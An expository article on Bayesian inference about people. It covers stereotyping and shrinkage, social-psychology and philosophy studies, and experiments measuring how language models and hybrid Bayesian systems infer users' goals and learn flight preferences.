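The best guesses about people vary less than the people do, so an observer who gives nearly the same answer for every student is not necessarily stereotyping. If the observer knows only that they are students, the best guess is 7 for each of them. After the observer sees one booking from each student, the best guesses have a spread of 1.4, and after four bookings 1.8, while the students themselves have a spread of 2.

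Estimates that make unusual people look more typical than they are don't prove stereotyping either. A correct observer who has seen four bookings will, on average, give an estimate of 3.8 for a student whose true score is 3. Checking how much the guesses vary can also miss a real fault. The observer who thinks the group mean is 9 makes guesses that are higher than the correct observer's but exactly as varied.

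This reasoning applies to best guesses about particular people. If a researcher instead asks for a thousand imaginary students, their scores should vary as much as real students' scores do. This distinction matters when testing whether language models make members of a group sound too much alike.

Comparing the guesses with the true values gives better evidence. If an observer guesses 5.0 for a group of students, their true average should be 5.0. For the observer who thinks the spread is 1, their true average would be 3.8 after four bookings.

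Another test is to change the label and keep the bookings the same. Calling the same person a working traveller instead of a student should lower the estimate by 3 points when there are no bookings, by 1.5 after one booking and by 0.6 after four. If it still lowers the estimate by 1.5 after four, the observer is giving the label too much weight. Either test requires the real figures for the people or groups concerned. Asking the observer for the group mean then helps to distinguish a false belief about the group from a failure to learn about the person.

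### What people believe about groups

People do exaggerate, at least about some groups. The stereotypical Floridian is elderly, but only about 17% of Florida's residents are. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), who give this example in *Stereotypes*, argue that people picture a group by whatever sets it apart from others. In their model, a type of person gets extra weight based on its share of the group divided by its share of a comparison group. Florida's age distribution is close to that of the rest of the country, but this ratio is highest for people over 65, so they come to mind first.

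On this account, a stereotype usually exaggerates a real difference between groups. The stereotype also depends on the comparison group. The Irish may seem red-haired compared with other Europeans, but Catholic compared with the Scots.

Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea on 301 people with pictures of cartoon children. In one version, 13 of the 25 girls wore purple shirts and 12 wore green. When the boys wore the same mix, 35% of participants misremembered green as the more common colour among the girls. That figure rose to 46% when the researchers changed only the boys' green shirts to blue, so that no boys wore green.

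They then compared what Americans believe about liberals and conservatives with how liberals and conservatives actually answer. In 109 of 111 comparisons, people thought the two sides were further apart than they were, by an average of 0.62 points on scales of six or seven points. For example, when asked how relevant it is to right and wrong whether someone cared for the weak, conservatives gave an average answer of 4.21 out of 6, but other people's average guess of their answer was 3.15. The exaggeration was slightly larger in the survey that asked about a typical liberal or conservative than in the one that asked about the parties, which may really be further apart than their voters.

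Bordalo and colleagues cite many studies that found people's beliefs about race and gender differences to be roughly accurate, and others that found people overestimate or underestimate the real differences.

### Whether individual evidence displaces the stereotype

An exaggerated group mean matters less as evidence about a person arrives, but only if people use that evidence. Fiske and Neuberg (1990), in *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, proposed that impressions range from judging someone almost entirely by category to judging them by their own attributes. People move along this scale gradually, depending partly on their attention and motivation. Shrinkage is also gradual, but the weight in its formula depends only on the evidence, so a busy observer and an interested one should reach the same estimate from the same evidence.

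When people state their judgments openly, they rely heavily on individual evidence. *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments…* (Rubinstein and Jussim, 2025) cites a large meta-analysis in which highly relevant information about a person had an effect of r = 0.71 on judgments, even when people also knew the person's group. The group label had an effect of only r = 0.25, even when people knew nothing else about the person. These results don't show that people weight the two correctly, because the size of such effects depends on how striking the experimenters made the information.

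The same pattern appears with invented groups. In an experiment described in *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects in implicit person perception*, participants learned that Niffians were competent and Laapians warm. When they knew nothing else about the individuals, they judged a Niffian more competent than a Laapian. When they read about a warm Niffian and a competent Laapian, they reversed the judgment.

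Evidence about an individual has less influence on indirect measures, such as tests that measure associations by how fast people sort words and faces. Such evidence reversed the stereotype in some of the studies that Rubinstein and Jussim review and only weakened it in others. It usually had little effect on whether people felt positively or negatively towards someone because of their group.

A fact's relevance to the question also matters. *The use of stereotypes and individuating information in political person perception* (Crawford, Jussim and colleagues, 2011) found that people gave priority to whichever fact was most specific to the question, whether that was someone's party or their position on an issue. This makes sense because a loosely related fact is noisier evidence.

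*People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2018) provides the closest check against Bayes' rule. The researchers asked 896 people to imagine a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Some participants learned that the man had performed surgery, and others that the woman had. Participants also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate what each participant should have concluded.

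| Average chance of being the doctor | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 68.7% | 29.6% |
| After learning that this person performed surgery | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| What Bayes' rule gives from participants' own estimates | 87.7% | 72.2% |

One relevant fact cut the gap from 39 points to 8. Bayes' rule, applied to participants' own estimates, predicted a gap of about 15, so on average they gave gender slightly too little weight.

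There is weak evidence of the opposite error. In *Predicting Choice Behavior of Group Members* (Spieß and Bekkering, 2020), 26 people learned which vases eight cartoon characters preferred, seeing each character up to 50 times. When characters wore the same logo, predictions moved towards the group's average preference and away from the character's own. But neither shift was statistically significant by itself, and the combined effect did not recur in a second round.

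People can also give the group too little weight. In a classic problem, they read a description of someone drawn from a pool of lawyers and engineers, then judge which profession the person belongs to. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reports that early participants seemed to ignore the proportions of the two professions and go by the description. Later studies reduced the error considerably by letting people watch the random draw. Participants who neglected the proportions still relied on a stereotype, because they judged how closely the description matched their picture of an engineer.

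### Using oneself as the starting point

When people know little about someone's group, they often start from their own preferences, as the observers in the study of decision speed did. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, examined whether this tendency fades. Thirty-one hungry participants learned which snack a partner had chosen from each of 20 pairs, seeing each pair 30 times and receiving feedback that was correct 80% of the time.

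Participants made more errors when the partner's taste differed from theirs. The difference was largest at the start but remained in the last ten rounds, after they had stopped improving. The effect of a prior alone would have mostly faded by then. In the model that best fitted the results, participants began with a prior based on their own taste, which gave way to evidence, but they also had a lasting bias towards their own favourite when answering. The same bias appeared in people who thought they were just learning "correct" snacks and didn't know another person was involved, so it may have little to do with how we think about others.

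In simulations using the participants' real tastes, a learner with these biases did 0.69 percentage points better than a neutral one, because most people's tastes overlap. When the researchers made tastes random, so that nobody's preferences predicted anyone else's, the biased learner did worse than the neutral one.

### Whether a sound guess can still wrong someone

Many people object to judging by group even when the statistics are right. Cao and colleagues told 199 participants that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors. They then rated someone who thought the man was more likely to be one, giving that person an average of 2.3 on scales from 1 to 7 for being fair, just, accurate and intelligent. In another study, people who had just made an unequal judgment about pilots criticised someone else for making one about doctors.

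Cao and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged the speaker statistically too, since someone who volunteers such an opinion is more likely to be sexist than to be a statistician. That could explain the disapproval without hypocrisy, but it leaves open whether the judgment itself is morally wrong.

A waiter who has read statistics on tipping might conclude that a black diner will tip badly. Basu (2018) argues in *The wrongs of racist beliefs* that we can wrong people by what we believe about them as well as by how we treat them. Basu adds that in an unjust world the evidence may support morally objectionable beliefs, so the statistics do not excuse the waiter.

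Basu's *Radical moral encroachment* (2019) makes the further claim that a belief needs stronger evidence when more is at stake morally. Basu (2020) explains in *A Tale of Two Doctrines* that the two claims are separable. One could agree that the waiter needs better evidence without agreeing that his belief, by itself, injures the diner.

The philosopher Georgi Gardiner rejects the idea that morality changes what the evidence justifies. In the podcast episode *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (Journal Entries, 2020), Gardiner argues that racist beliefs are irrational because they lack evidence or rest on statistical mistakes. In another reply, *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* denies that a belief can itself wrong anyone. It distinguishes beliefs from related things that might, which could include treating the diner badly.

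Gardiner's reply covers much ordinary stereotyping, including all four faults in the table. The waiter, for instance, turned a difference between averages into a conclusion about one diner. But the reply doesn't settle the case of an observer who makes no mistake. Even that observer's errors fall unevenly. The method works well for students in general, but those who care little about price will keep seeing cheap, uncomfortable flights until they have made enough bookings to outweigh the group average.

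How the observer uses the estimate therefore matters at least as much as the estimate itself. A mean of 7 with a spread of 2 does not justify believing that this student cares about price. An assistant that takes the uncertainty into account can show both fares or ask the student. Acting on the group average alone is hard to defend when a single question would settle the matter, even if the arithmetic is sound.

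## Experiments on what models infer from a single choice

Liu and colleagues gave five language models the 47 choices that Jern's students had ranked. GPT-4 Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 at once, so the researchers showed the models two choices at a time and asked which one more strongly suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. In one pair, the first person takes a bag holding a single black sweet and leaves a bag of four other colours. The second person takes the only bag on offer, which holds a black sweet and three others. The first choice is better evidence that the person likes black sweets.

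The 47 choices make 1,081 pairs. Most models judged every pair 43 times for sweets and 42 times for electric shocks, to match the number of students, but Claude 3 Opus did so only five times because of the cost. The researchers ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won. They tested the models in April and May 2024 with two prompts, one asking for an immediate answer and the other asking the model to think step by step first. The table shows how closely each model's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking.

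| Model and release date | Sweets, immediate answer | Sweets, with reasoning | Shocks, immediate answer | Shocks, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (April 2024) | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

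For sweets, whether a model reasoned before answering mattered more than which model it was, at least among the four larger models. The immediate answers seem to rely on a shortcut, ranking choices by how surprising they are. GPT-4o's immediate ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with a ranking by surprise, but only about 0.60 with the Bayesian ranking. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its correlation with the Bayesian ranking rose to about 0.95.

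Shocks are harder because almost anyone would choose one over two, so that choice suggests very little about a person's preferences. Choosing one sweet over two, by contrast, suggests a strong liking for it. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking of the shocks had a correlation of 0.87 with the students' ranking but at most 0.74 with the Bayesian model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and language models may share some rules of thumb that the Bayesian model lacks.

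A ranking shows how a model orders the evidence, but not how much each choice changes its estimate. Two observers could rank the cards in the same order even if one thinks a person who chooses X over A is 69% likely to like X and the other thinks 99%. We therefore can't tell from the 0.97 whether GPT-4o was too sure.

### Predicting what people will choose

In their other experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models to predict people's choices between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem, so the researchers could compare the predictions with people's actual choices.

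With reasoning, GPT-4o nearly always predicted that people would take the gamble that pays more on average. Its predictions correlated 0.94 with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The other models' correlations with the rule ranged from 0.57 for Llama 3 8B to 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 comes from the scoring, because the model gave a single answer to each problem while the human data are percentages. But the scoring can't explain most of the gap. If the majority always took the better-paying gamble, and its share was spread evenly between 50% and 100% across problems, people's correlation with the rule would still be about 0.87.

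Overall, GPT-4o's predictions correlated better with people's real choices when it reasoned (0.61) than when it answered immediately (0.48). Its immediate answers were noisy, and an analysis of those from GPT-4 Turbo suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities. Reasoning removed that kind of error, but the models then predicted choices as if people did the arithmetic and followed it.

The question's wording may have encouraged this assumption. The prompt described a person who chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and a model that takes this literally should predict the gamble with the higher average payoff. The experiment therefore measures both how models apply a stated goal and what they assume about people.

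A small variation suggests that the models could have predicted less rational choices. When the researchers told GPT-4o that the chooser was a monkey, its predictions followed the highest-average rule less closely, at 0.87, and correlated 0.63 with real people's choices. When they described the chooser as a man or woman of a particular age, that correlation was only 0.53 to 0.55, and age and sex made almost no difference. GPT-4o apparently assumed by default that people choose more rationally than they do, but could relax that assumption when the description gave it a reason to.

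Asking GPT-4o for the percentage of people who would take each gamble also reduced its average squared error from 0.164 to 0.128, but did not improve the correlation between its predictions and real choices.

### Agreeing with observers but misreading the person

The sweets task compares the models' answers with what observers conclude about an imaginary person, while the gambling task compares them with what real people chose. A model that shares the observers' assumptions will do well on the sweets task, even if those assumptions are false.

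A traveller who pays $30 to insure a $300 fare may be certain to go and simply hate the thought of losing $300. But an observer who assumes that people only want to save money on average will infer that the chance of losing the fare is at least 10%, because otherwise the insurance wouldn't be worth buying. The observer will conclude that the traveller's plans are shaky, and an assistant that reasons the same way might start suggesting flexible hotels. If most human observers made this mistake, a model that made it too would score perfectly on a test of agreement with them.

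The sweets task can't detect this kind of mistake because it involves no risk, false beliefs or temptation. Assuming that people take what they like causes almost no errors there.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models consistently assume people are more rational than they are, both when predicting choices and when explaining them. The evidence is good that the models they tested treated people as roughly rational in both tasks. The evidence that this overestimates people's rationality is weaker in the sweets task, where the people choosing were imaginary. The researchers also did not ask people to predict others' choices between gambles. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to be less swayed by risk than those others actually are, so people might have made some of the same errors as the models.

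They propose training some models to match what people expect of one another, and training others, built to simulate people, to match what people do. An assistant that advises someone also needs to be right about that particular person, which neither goal guarantees.

### Had the models seen the task before?

Jern and colleagues published their experiment in 2017, so it may be in the models' training data. Liu and colleagues accept this but argue that it would not have helped, because their own version rewrote the instructions, turned one ranking into 1,081 comparisons, and shuffled the colours, the bags and the order of the choices.

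These changes make it unlikely that a model recalled the students' ranking. The large gain from reasoning also suggests this, since a memorised answer should be available immediately. But a model could still have read the principle that giving up more options is stronger evidence, along with the reason for it, and applied it to a new pair of bags. The test would not show whether such a model could have worked out the principle for itself.

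Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check in *CogGym*, a collection of 258 published psychology experiments for comparing models with people. They showed models materials from the experiments and asked for the original paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175 titles correctly, Gemini 3 Flash named 18, and Claude Opus 4.7 named five. Models did not match people significantly better on the experiments whose titles they came closer to naming. This is reassuring, although a model can know a famous result without remembering the paper's title.

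### What newer models do

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 47-choice task on the reasoning models of 2026. The results above describe models more than two years old, and newer ones may do better, particularly at the shocks.

In *CogGym*, the nearest substitute, Wu and colleagues tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on problems that include judging other people's minds, assigning blame and predicting how objects move. They measured fit by the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's. The best model reached 0.59 on the text-only experiments, compared with 0.93 when one half of the human participants' answers were used to predict the other half's. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.97 on the sweets task is 0.94 when squared, so that task was probably much easier for models than most.

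Larger models matched people better. Among models with published weights, newer ones did not fit the text experiments significantly better than older ones of the same size. Results also varied widely within each topic. The same model could match people almost perfectly on one experiment and hardly at all on another, sometimes within a single paper. This variation is a reason not to generalise from results on 47 choices between sweets.

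In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, Wu and colleagues found no sign that models match people poorly because they reason better than people do. People averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model also resembled people more where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Eleven experiments are too few to settle the question, and most of the others asked for judgments that have no correct answer.

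Models also do not always choose rationally themselves. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium version when the prompt encouraged it to think about enjoyment, for instance by calling the purchase a treat, as when the prompt stressed practicality. People shift in the same direction. But in the ten models where the researchers could measure the weight given to price and quality, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt changed both weights in the way a leading theory of human choice predicts. Reasoning did not reliably make the models steadier or more like people. These results concern the models' own choices, not what they expect others to choose.

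### Inferring what a learner knows

An observer who already knows what someone wants can use a choice to infer what that person knows. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a teaching game to test whether language models do this. A learner moves down a network of circles, collecting the points in each circle visited, but knows only some of the links between circles. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and can reveal one link.

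In an example from the instructions, the learner finishes at a circle worth 1 point, although the previous circle also links to one worth 3. A learner who wanted points would have taken that link if they had known about it, so this learner probably didn't know. Revealing the link raises their score from 4 to 6. With less effort, a teacher could ignore the route and reveal whichever link joins the most valuable circles. This often works, but it can waste the hint on a link the learner already knows.

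The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared formulas for explaining each model's choices. The best fit for most models was an ideal Bayesian teacher, which works out what the learner probably doesn't know and reveals the most useful link. Human teachers were more divided. Some reasoned about the learner, while others relied on shortcuts. For seven models, the networks that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the model, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.89.

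In a second experiment, some models first had to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know. This exercise improves people's teaching, even after they stop doing it. The models generally marked sensible links, but their later teaching did not reliably improve. Several models taught worse after an exercise in which they instead marked links to the most valuable circles. A model can evidently describe what someone knows reasonably well without making better use of that knowledge, and assistants that write profiles of their users may have the same problem.

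Harootonian and colleagues caution that a good fit to the Bayesian formula doesn't prove that a model represents the learner's mind. The model could have learned a complicated rule that maps routes and points directly to good hints. The inference was also unusually safe in this game because the learner was a program that always took the best route it knew, and the instructions told the models to assume this. A human student who knew about the link but overlooked it would need different help.

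### Giving the calculation to a separate program

Some researchers use a language model for only part of the inference. A conventional Bayesian program can calculate what an action reveals about a person's goals, but someone has to list the possible goals and write the rules of the situation in code. A language model can produce both from a description in ordinary language, and the program then does the calculation.

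Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, tested this division of labour on 18 stories about a game show. A contestant, Alice, tries to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, and some trophies are behind locked doors. GPT-3.5 translates the story into code that records where things are, which keys open which doors and what Alice did. The program then finds the shortest route to each trophy and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each one is to be Alice's goal, assuming that she usually moves efficiently and is somewhat more likely to want a nearby trophy.

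In one story, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver is 3 steps south and the bronze is 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both picked silver as the trophy she most likely wanted, but people picked bronze because she had walked past the silver.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why people were right. Suppose the prior for each trophy is proportional to 1 divided by its distance, as in NIPE, and Alice makes the sensible move nine times out of ten. Her first three steps fit silver and bronze equally well and practically rule out gold, so silver, which is nearer, stays ahead by 5 to 3. Her fourth step is the sensible move if she wants bronze, so it has a nine in ten chance in that case, but at most a one in ten chance if she wants silver. The odds for bronze are now at least (3 × 0.9) to (5 × 0.1), or 27 to 5, which is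 a probability of about 84%.

Across all the stories, NIPE's answers correlated 0.93 with the average ratings of 46 people, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 (both March 2023 versions). The two GPT models did especially badly when the story said that a key opens only doors of a different colour. GPT-3.5's answers then correlated negatively with people's, as if it were matching keys to doors of the same colour. But the researchers did not ask either model to reason first, and reasoning made a large difference in Liu's experiment a year later, so the comparison probably overstates what the separate program adds.

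*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer test with a later system, LIRAS, which reads pictures as well as text. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model from early 2025, writes the rules of the environment and a description of the person, including what they might want, what they can see and which actions might take effort. The Bayesian program then infers the person's goals, beliefs or preferences. The researchers compared LIRAS with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The table shows how well each system's inferences correlate with people's judgments.

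| What people and models judged | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | o3 alone | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which food truck a student prefers | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| What the student believes about the trucks | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| How much an astronaut values each package | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| How hard the astronaut finds each terrain | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Which gem a player wants, with ordinary keys | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
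| Which gem, when keys are reusable | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Which gem, when key and door colours must differ | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The separate program mattered. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the same code but had to answer the questions itself, it did little better overall than it had alone. The model had to calculate what the person's actions implied as well as describe the situation correctly. Yet o3 matched or slightly beat the full system on several tasks without a separate program, and a stronger model from 2026 might close more of the gap.

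One reason o3 fell short was that it did not reinterpret an action when the rules changed. In one maze, a player passes up some nearby blue keys. If each key works only once, this suggests the player wants gem B, since the other gems require more keys. If keys are reusable, a single key further on would also open the way to gem A, and people rated A and B about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment, but the other models still favoured B.

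The food truck and astronaut experiments also bear on the role of training data. Both were published in 2016 or 2017, yet o3 did poorly on most of the questions about them. Publishing an experiment evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will answer questions about it well, although pictures may be harder for a model to connect with text from its training data than a written description would be.

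### Letting the model propose the explanations

NIPE needs a fixed list of possible goals, such as the three trophies, but real users don't come with one. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes LAIP, a system in which the language model itself proposes possible explanations and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. Ordinary arithmetic then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

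In the main test of LAIP, someone walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes back to eat at a Chinese one. The person passed up an open Mexican restaurant, so the best explanation is that they prefer Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o proposed 20 possible explanations, and LAIP, using the same model, gave this one a probability of 48%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1%, or 12% when instructed to follow LAIP's steps within a single prompt. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP gave the same explanation only 0.3%.

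Applying Bayes' rule separately helped small models most. GPT-4o did about as well when it applied the rule itself, if it first estimated the likelihoods one explanation at a time. Its gain therefore came mainly from having to consider how each kind of person would have acted.

For the restaurant task, Gelpí and colleagues compared LAIP with an ideal Bayesian observer and did not collect human judgments. LAIP's correlation with the observer was 0.94, and they noted that people had agreed closely with such an observer in similar experiments. On a separate set of questions about what someone is looking for in an apartment, people answered 74% correctly, LAIP with GPT-4 67.5%, and GPT-4 alone 34%.

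Another LAIP example resembles the case of the flight booker whose employer caps the fare. Carol wants to take her colleague Alice to a restaurant for her birthday and has seen her choose food four times. Alice picked Thai food once. The other three times she ate something plain, because she was ill or had little else to choose from. GPT-4o alone put 62% of its probability on explanations in which Alice likes plain or comforting food, and 5% on her real preferences, which were Thai and Indian. LAIP put 37% on her real preferences. It discounted the plain meals because someone who loved Thai food would also have eaten them in those circumstances. Another language model played Alice, so the example shows how the method works but not how well it would do with real colleagues.

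In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) automate a further step, deciding which factors to include in the inference. The system starts with as few factors as possible. If the answer is still too uncertain, it adds another factor, such as the person's goal or what they could see, or looks further back in time. GPT-4o supplies the possible explanations and all the probabilities, which the system combines using Bayes' rule.

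In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge, and the system must estimate how likely she is to think they are fresh. Its first attempt leaves out what she does next and gives a probability of 50%. It then adds her goal and her actions, which are informative because she arranges the roses for a customer.

Across five sets of questions, AutoToM answered 81% correctly and GPT-4o alone 63%. papernotes' *AutoToM*, a summary of the version published at the NeurIPS conference, reports 82% for the system and 74% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025. Reasoning had therefore already closed about half of the gap between GPT-4o and AutoToM. The scores measure how often a system gives the set answer, not how closely its uncertainty matches people's.

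AutoToM's stopping rule favors models of the situation that give confident answers, with a small penalty for each added factor, but it cannot check whether those answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes proposes irrelevant explanations or misjudges the probabilities when several explanations are similar. Such misjudgments can make the system stop early with a confident but wrong answer.

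All of these systems also assume that people act fairly sensibly. In NIPE and LIRAS, this assumption is part of the program. In LAIP and AutoToM, it comes from the language model's estimates of what someone with a given goal would do. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the explanations a language model generates may themselves be biased or stereotyped, and Bayes' rule can only weigh the explanations the model generates. If none of them is that an employer limits the fare, observing more bookings will only shift probability between thrift and a dislike of early mornings.

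## Experiments on learning a user's preferences over repeated choices

An assistant that sees which flight a user chooses after each search should give better recommendations as it sees more choices. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested barely improved, but they also found a way to train small models to do much better.

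### The flight task

A language model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it receives three flight options, each with its departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The user replies with the flight they wanted but never explains why.

Qiu and colleagues adapted the task from a game in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), where people playing the user could describe the flight they wanted. A request for "the JetBlue flight" shows that the airline matters, whereas the booking alone might suggest that the user likes expensive flights. Qiu and colleagues left out these descriptions, so the model must infer the user's preferences from the choices alone.

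Each simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature. A user with a price weight of −1 strongly prefers cheap flights, and one with a weight of 1 strongly prefers expensive ones. The user always picks the flight with the highest total score. Five possible weights for each of four features make 625 combinations, and removing the user whose weights are all 0 leaves 624. All 624 appear equally often, so users who want long, expensive flights are as common as users who want short, cheap ones.

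After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights without revealing the answers. They compared the model with a "Bayesian assistant", a program that starts by treating all 624 kinds of user as equally likely. After every choice, the program rules out each kind of user who would have chosen differently and divides the probability among the rest. It then averages the remaining users' weights and recommends the flight that scores highest using those averages. The program can do this calculation exactly because there are only 624 kinds of user.

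### One update, step by step

A version with only price and duration shows how this works. Each feature can have one of five weights, which makes 25 combinations. Excluding the one that represents no preferences leaves 24 kinds of user. Price and duration run from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A flight's score is the price weight times the price, plus the duration weight times the duration.

| Round | Flight | Price | Duration | User's choice |
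|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.9 | Chosen |
| 1 | B | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
| 1 | C | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| 2 | D | 0.5 | 0.2 | Chosen |
| 2 | E | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| 2 | F | 0.3 | 0.9 | |

In the first round, the user chooses flight A, which is cheap and slow. Someone with a price weight of −0.5 and a duration weight of −1 would have scored A at −0.95 and B at −0.65 and chosen B, so the assistant rules out that kind of user. Twelve of the 24 kinds of user would have chosen A, and the probability of each rises from 1/24 to 1/12. Nine of the twelve want low prices, so the probability that this user does rises from 42% to 75%. The assistant learns less about duration, because seven of the twelve like long flights, three like short ones and two don't care.

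The average weights are now −0.54 for price and 0.29 for duration, which makes F the best guess for the second round. But the user takes D, which costs a little more and is much shorter. Only three of the twelve kinds of user would have chosen D, and all three want flights that are both cheap and short. The assistant's guess was still sensible, since the other nine would have taken F.

### How much the models learned

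The table shows how often each assistant picked the user's favourite flight.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
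| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The small models did little better than guessing and barely improved after the first round. Llama 3 70B, the clearest exception, gained 13 points, more than people did, but that only brought it to the level the Bayesian assistant reached after one choice.

The human figures come from 720 people, each playing the assistant for one of 48 simulated users. Their scores cover only the flights in the rounds, while the models were also tested on the 100 new sets, so the comparison is rough. People also fell well short of the Bayesian assistant. In one example, many kept recommending the cheapest flight to a user who cared about departure time and duration but not price.

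*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary of the research for a general audience, gives the same habit as an example of what untrained models do. This description fits some models better than others. Before the first round, the researchers asked the models what users would prefer. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to predict a preference for cheap, short and early flights, while Gemma 2 9B mostly predicted no preference, except for fewer stops.

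The unusual mix of simulated users also lowers the scores. A model that predicts people will prefer cheap flights does badly when half of the users with a view on price prefer expensive ones. When the researchers kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched those that real people reported, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose to about 60%, so its prior was fairly good for real travellers. But a prior that fits the simulated users poorly can't explain why five rounds of corrections made no difference with the full set.

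Even after five rounds, Gemma 2 9B was less accurate for users with uncommon tastes, whose preferences were further from its initial expectations. The Bayesian assistant's accuracy did not drop for these users. Gemma resembles the observer in the earlier student traveller example who ignores the bookings and keeps assuming the group average.

### What did not help

Qiu and colleagues tried several changes with Gemma 2 9B and measured accuracy in two ways. In the first, the model recommended a flight directly. In the second, it rated how much the user cared about each feature, and a program used those ratings to choose the flight.

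| Version of the task | Model chooses | Program chooses from the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 48% |
| Prompt to think step by step | 39% | 46% |
| Model's own ratings added to the prompt | 38% | 53% |
| Flight details as numbers from 0 to 1 | 36% | 39% |
| Thirty rounds instead of five | 37% | 43% |
| Bayesian assistant's beliefs added to the prompt | 38% | 62% |

Twenty-five more rounds of evidence did not help, so Gemma wasn't just learning slowly. Even when the prompt described the user's likely preferences (last row), it chose the right flight only 38% of the time. Gemma was bad both at learning what the user wanted and at acting on that information.

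Gemma 2 9B's failure with step-by-step reasoning doesn't show that such reasoning would be useless in a stronger model. Gemma 2 9B is small, and its makers did not train it to reason at length before answering. In the experiment with bags of sweets, reasoning greatly improved the larger models' rankings.

### Learning from a teacher's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then generated ten example conversations for each simulated user, 6,240 in all, and used them to train three small models with supervised fine-tuning. This method adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to reproduce the assistant's side of the conversation.

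The experiments compared two teachers, an "oracle" and a Bayesian assistant. The oracle knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The Bayesian assistant had to learn the preferences from the user's choices and was often wrong in the early rounds. Training a language model on the Bayesian assistant's conversations with users is called Bayesian teaching.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Untrained | Taught right answers | Taught the Bayesian assistant's guesses |
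|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian assistant is a better teacher than the oracle, even though it makes mistakes and the oracle doesn't. The two-feature example suggests why. After the user has taken flight A, twelve kinds of user remain possible. In the second round, the oracle recommends F for nine of them and D for the other three, although the conversation so far is identical. The student can't predict which answer will be right, because the conversation doesn't yet contain the evidence. The Bayesian assistant recommends F for all twelve, so the student can learn a consistent link between what the user has done and what to recommend next.

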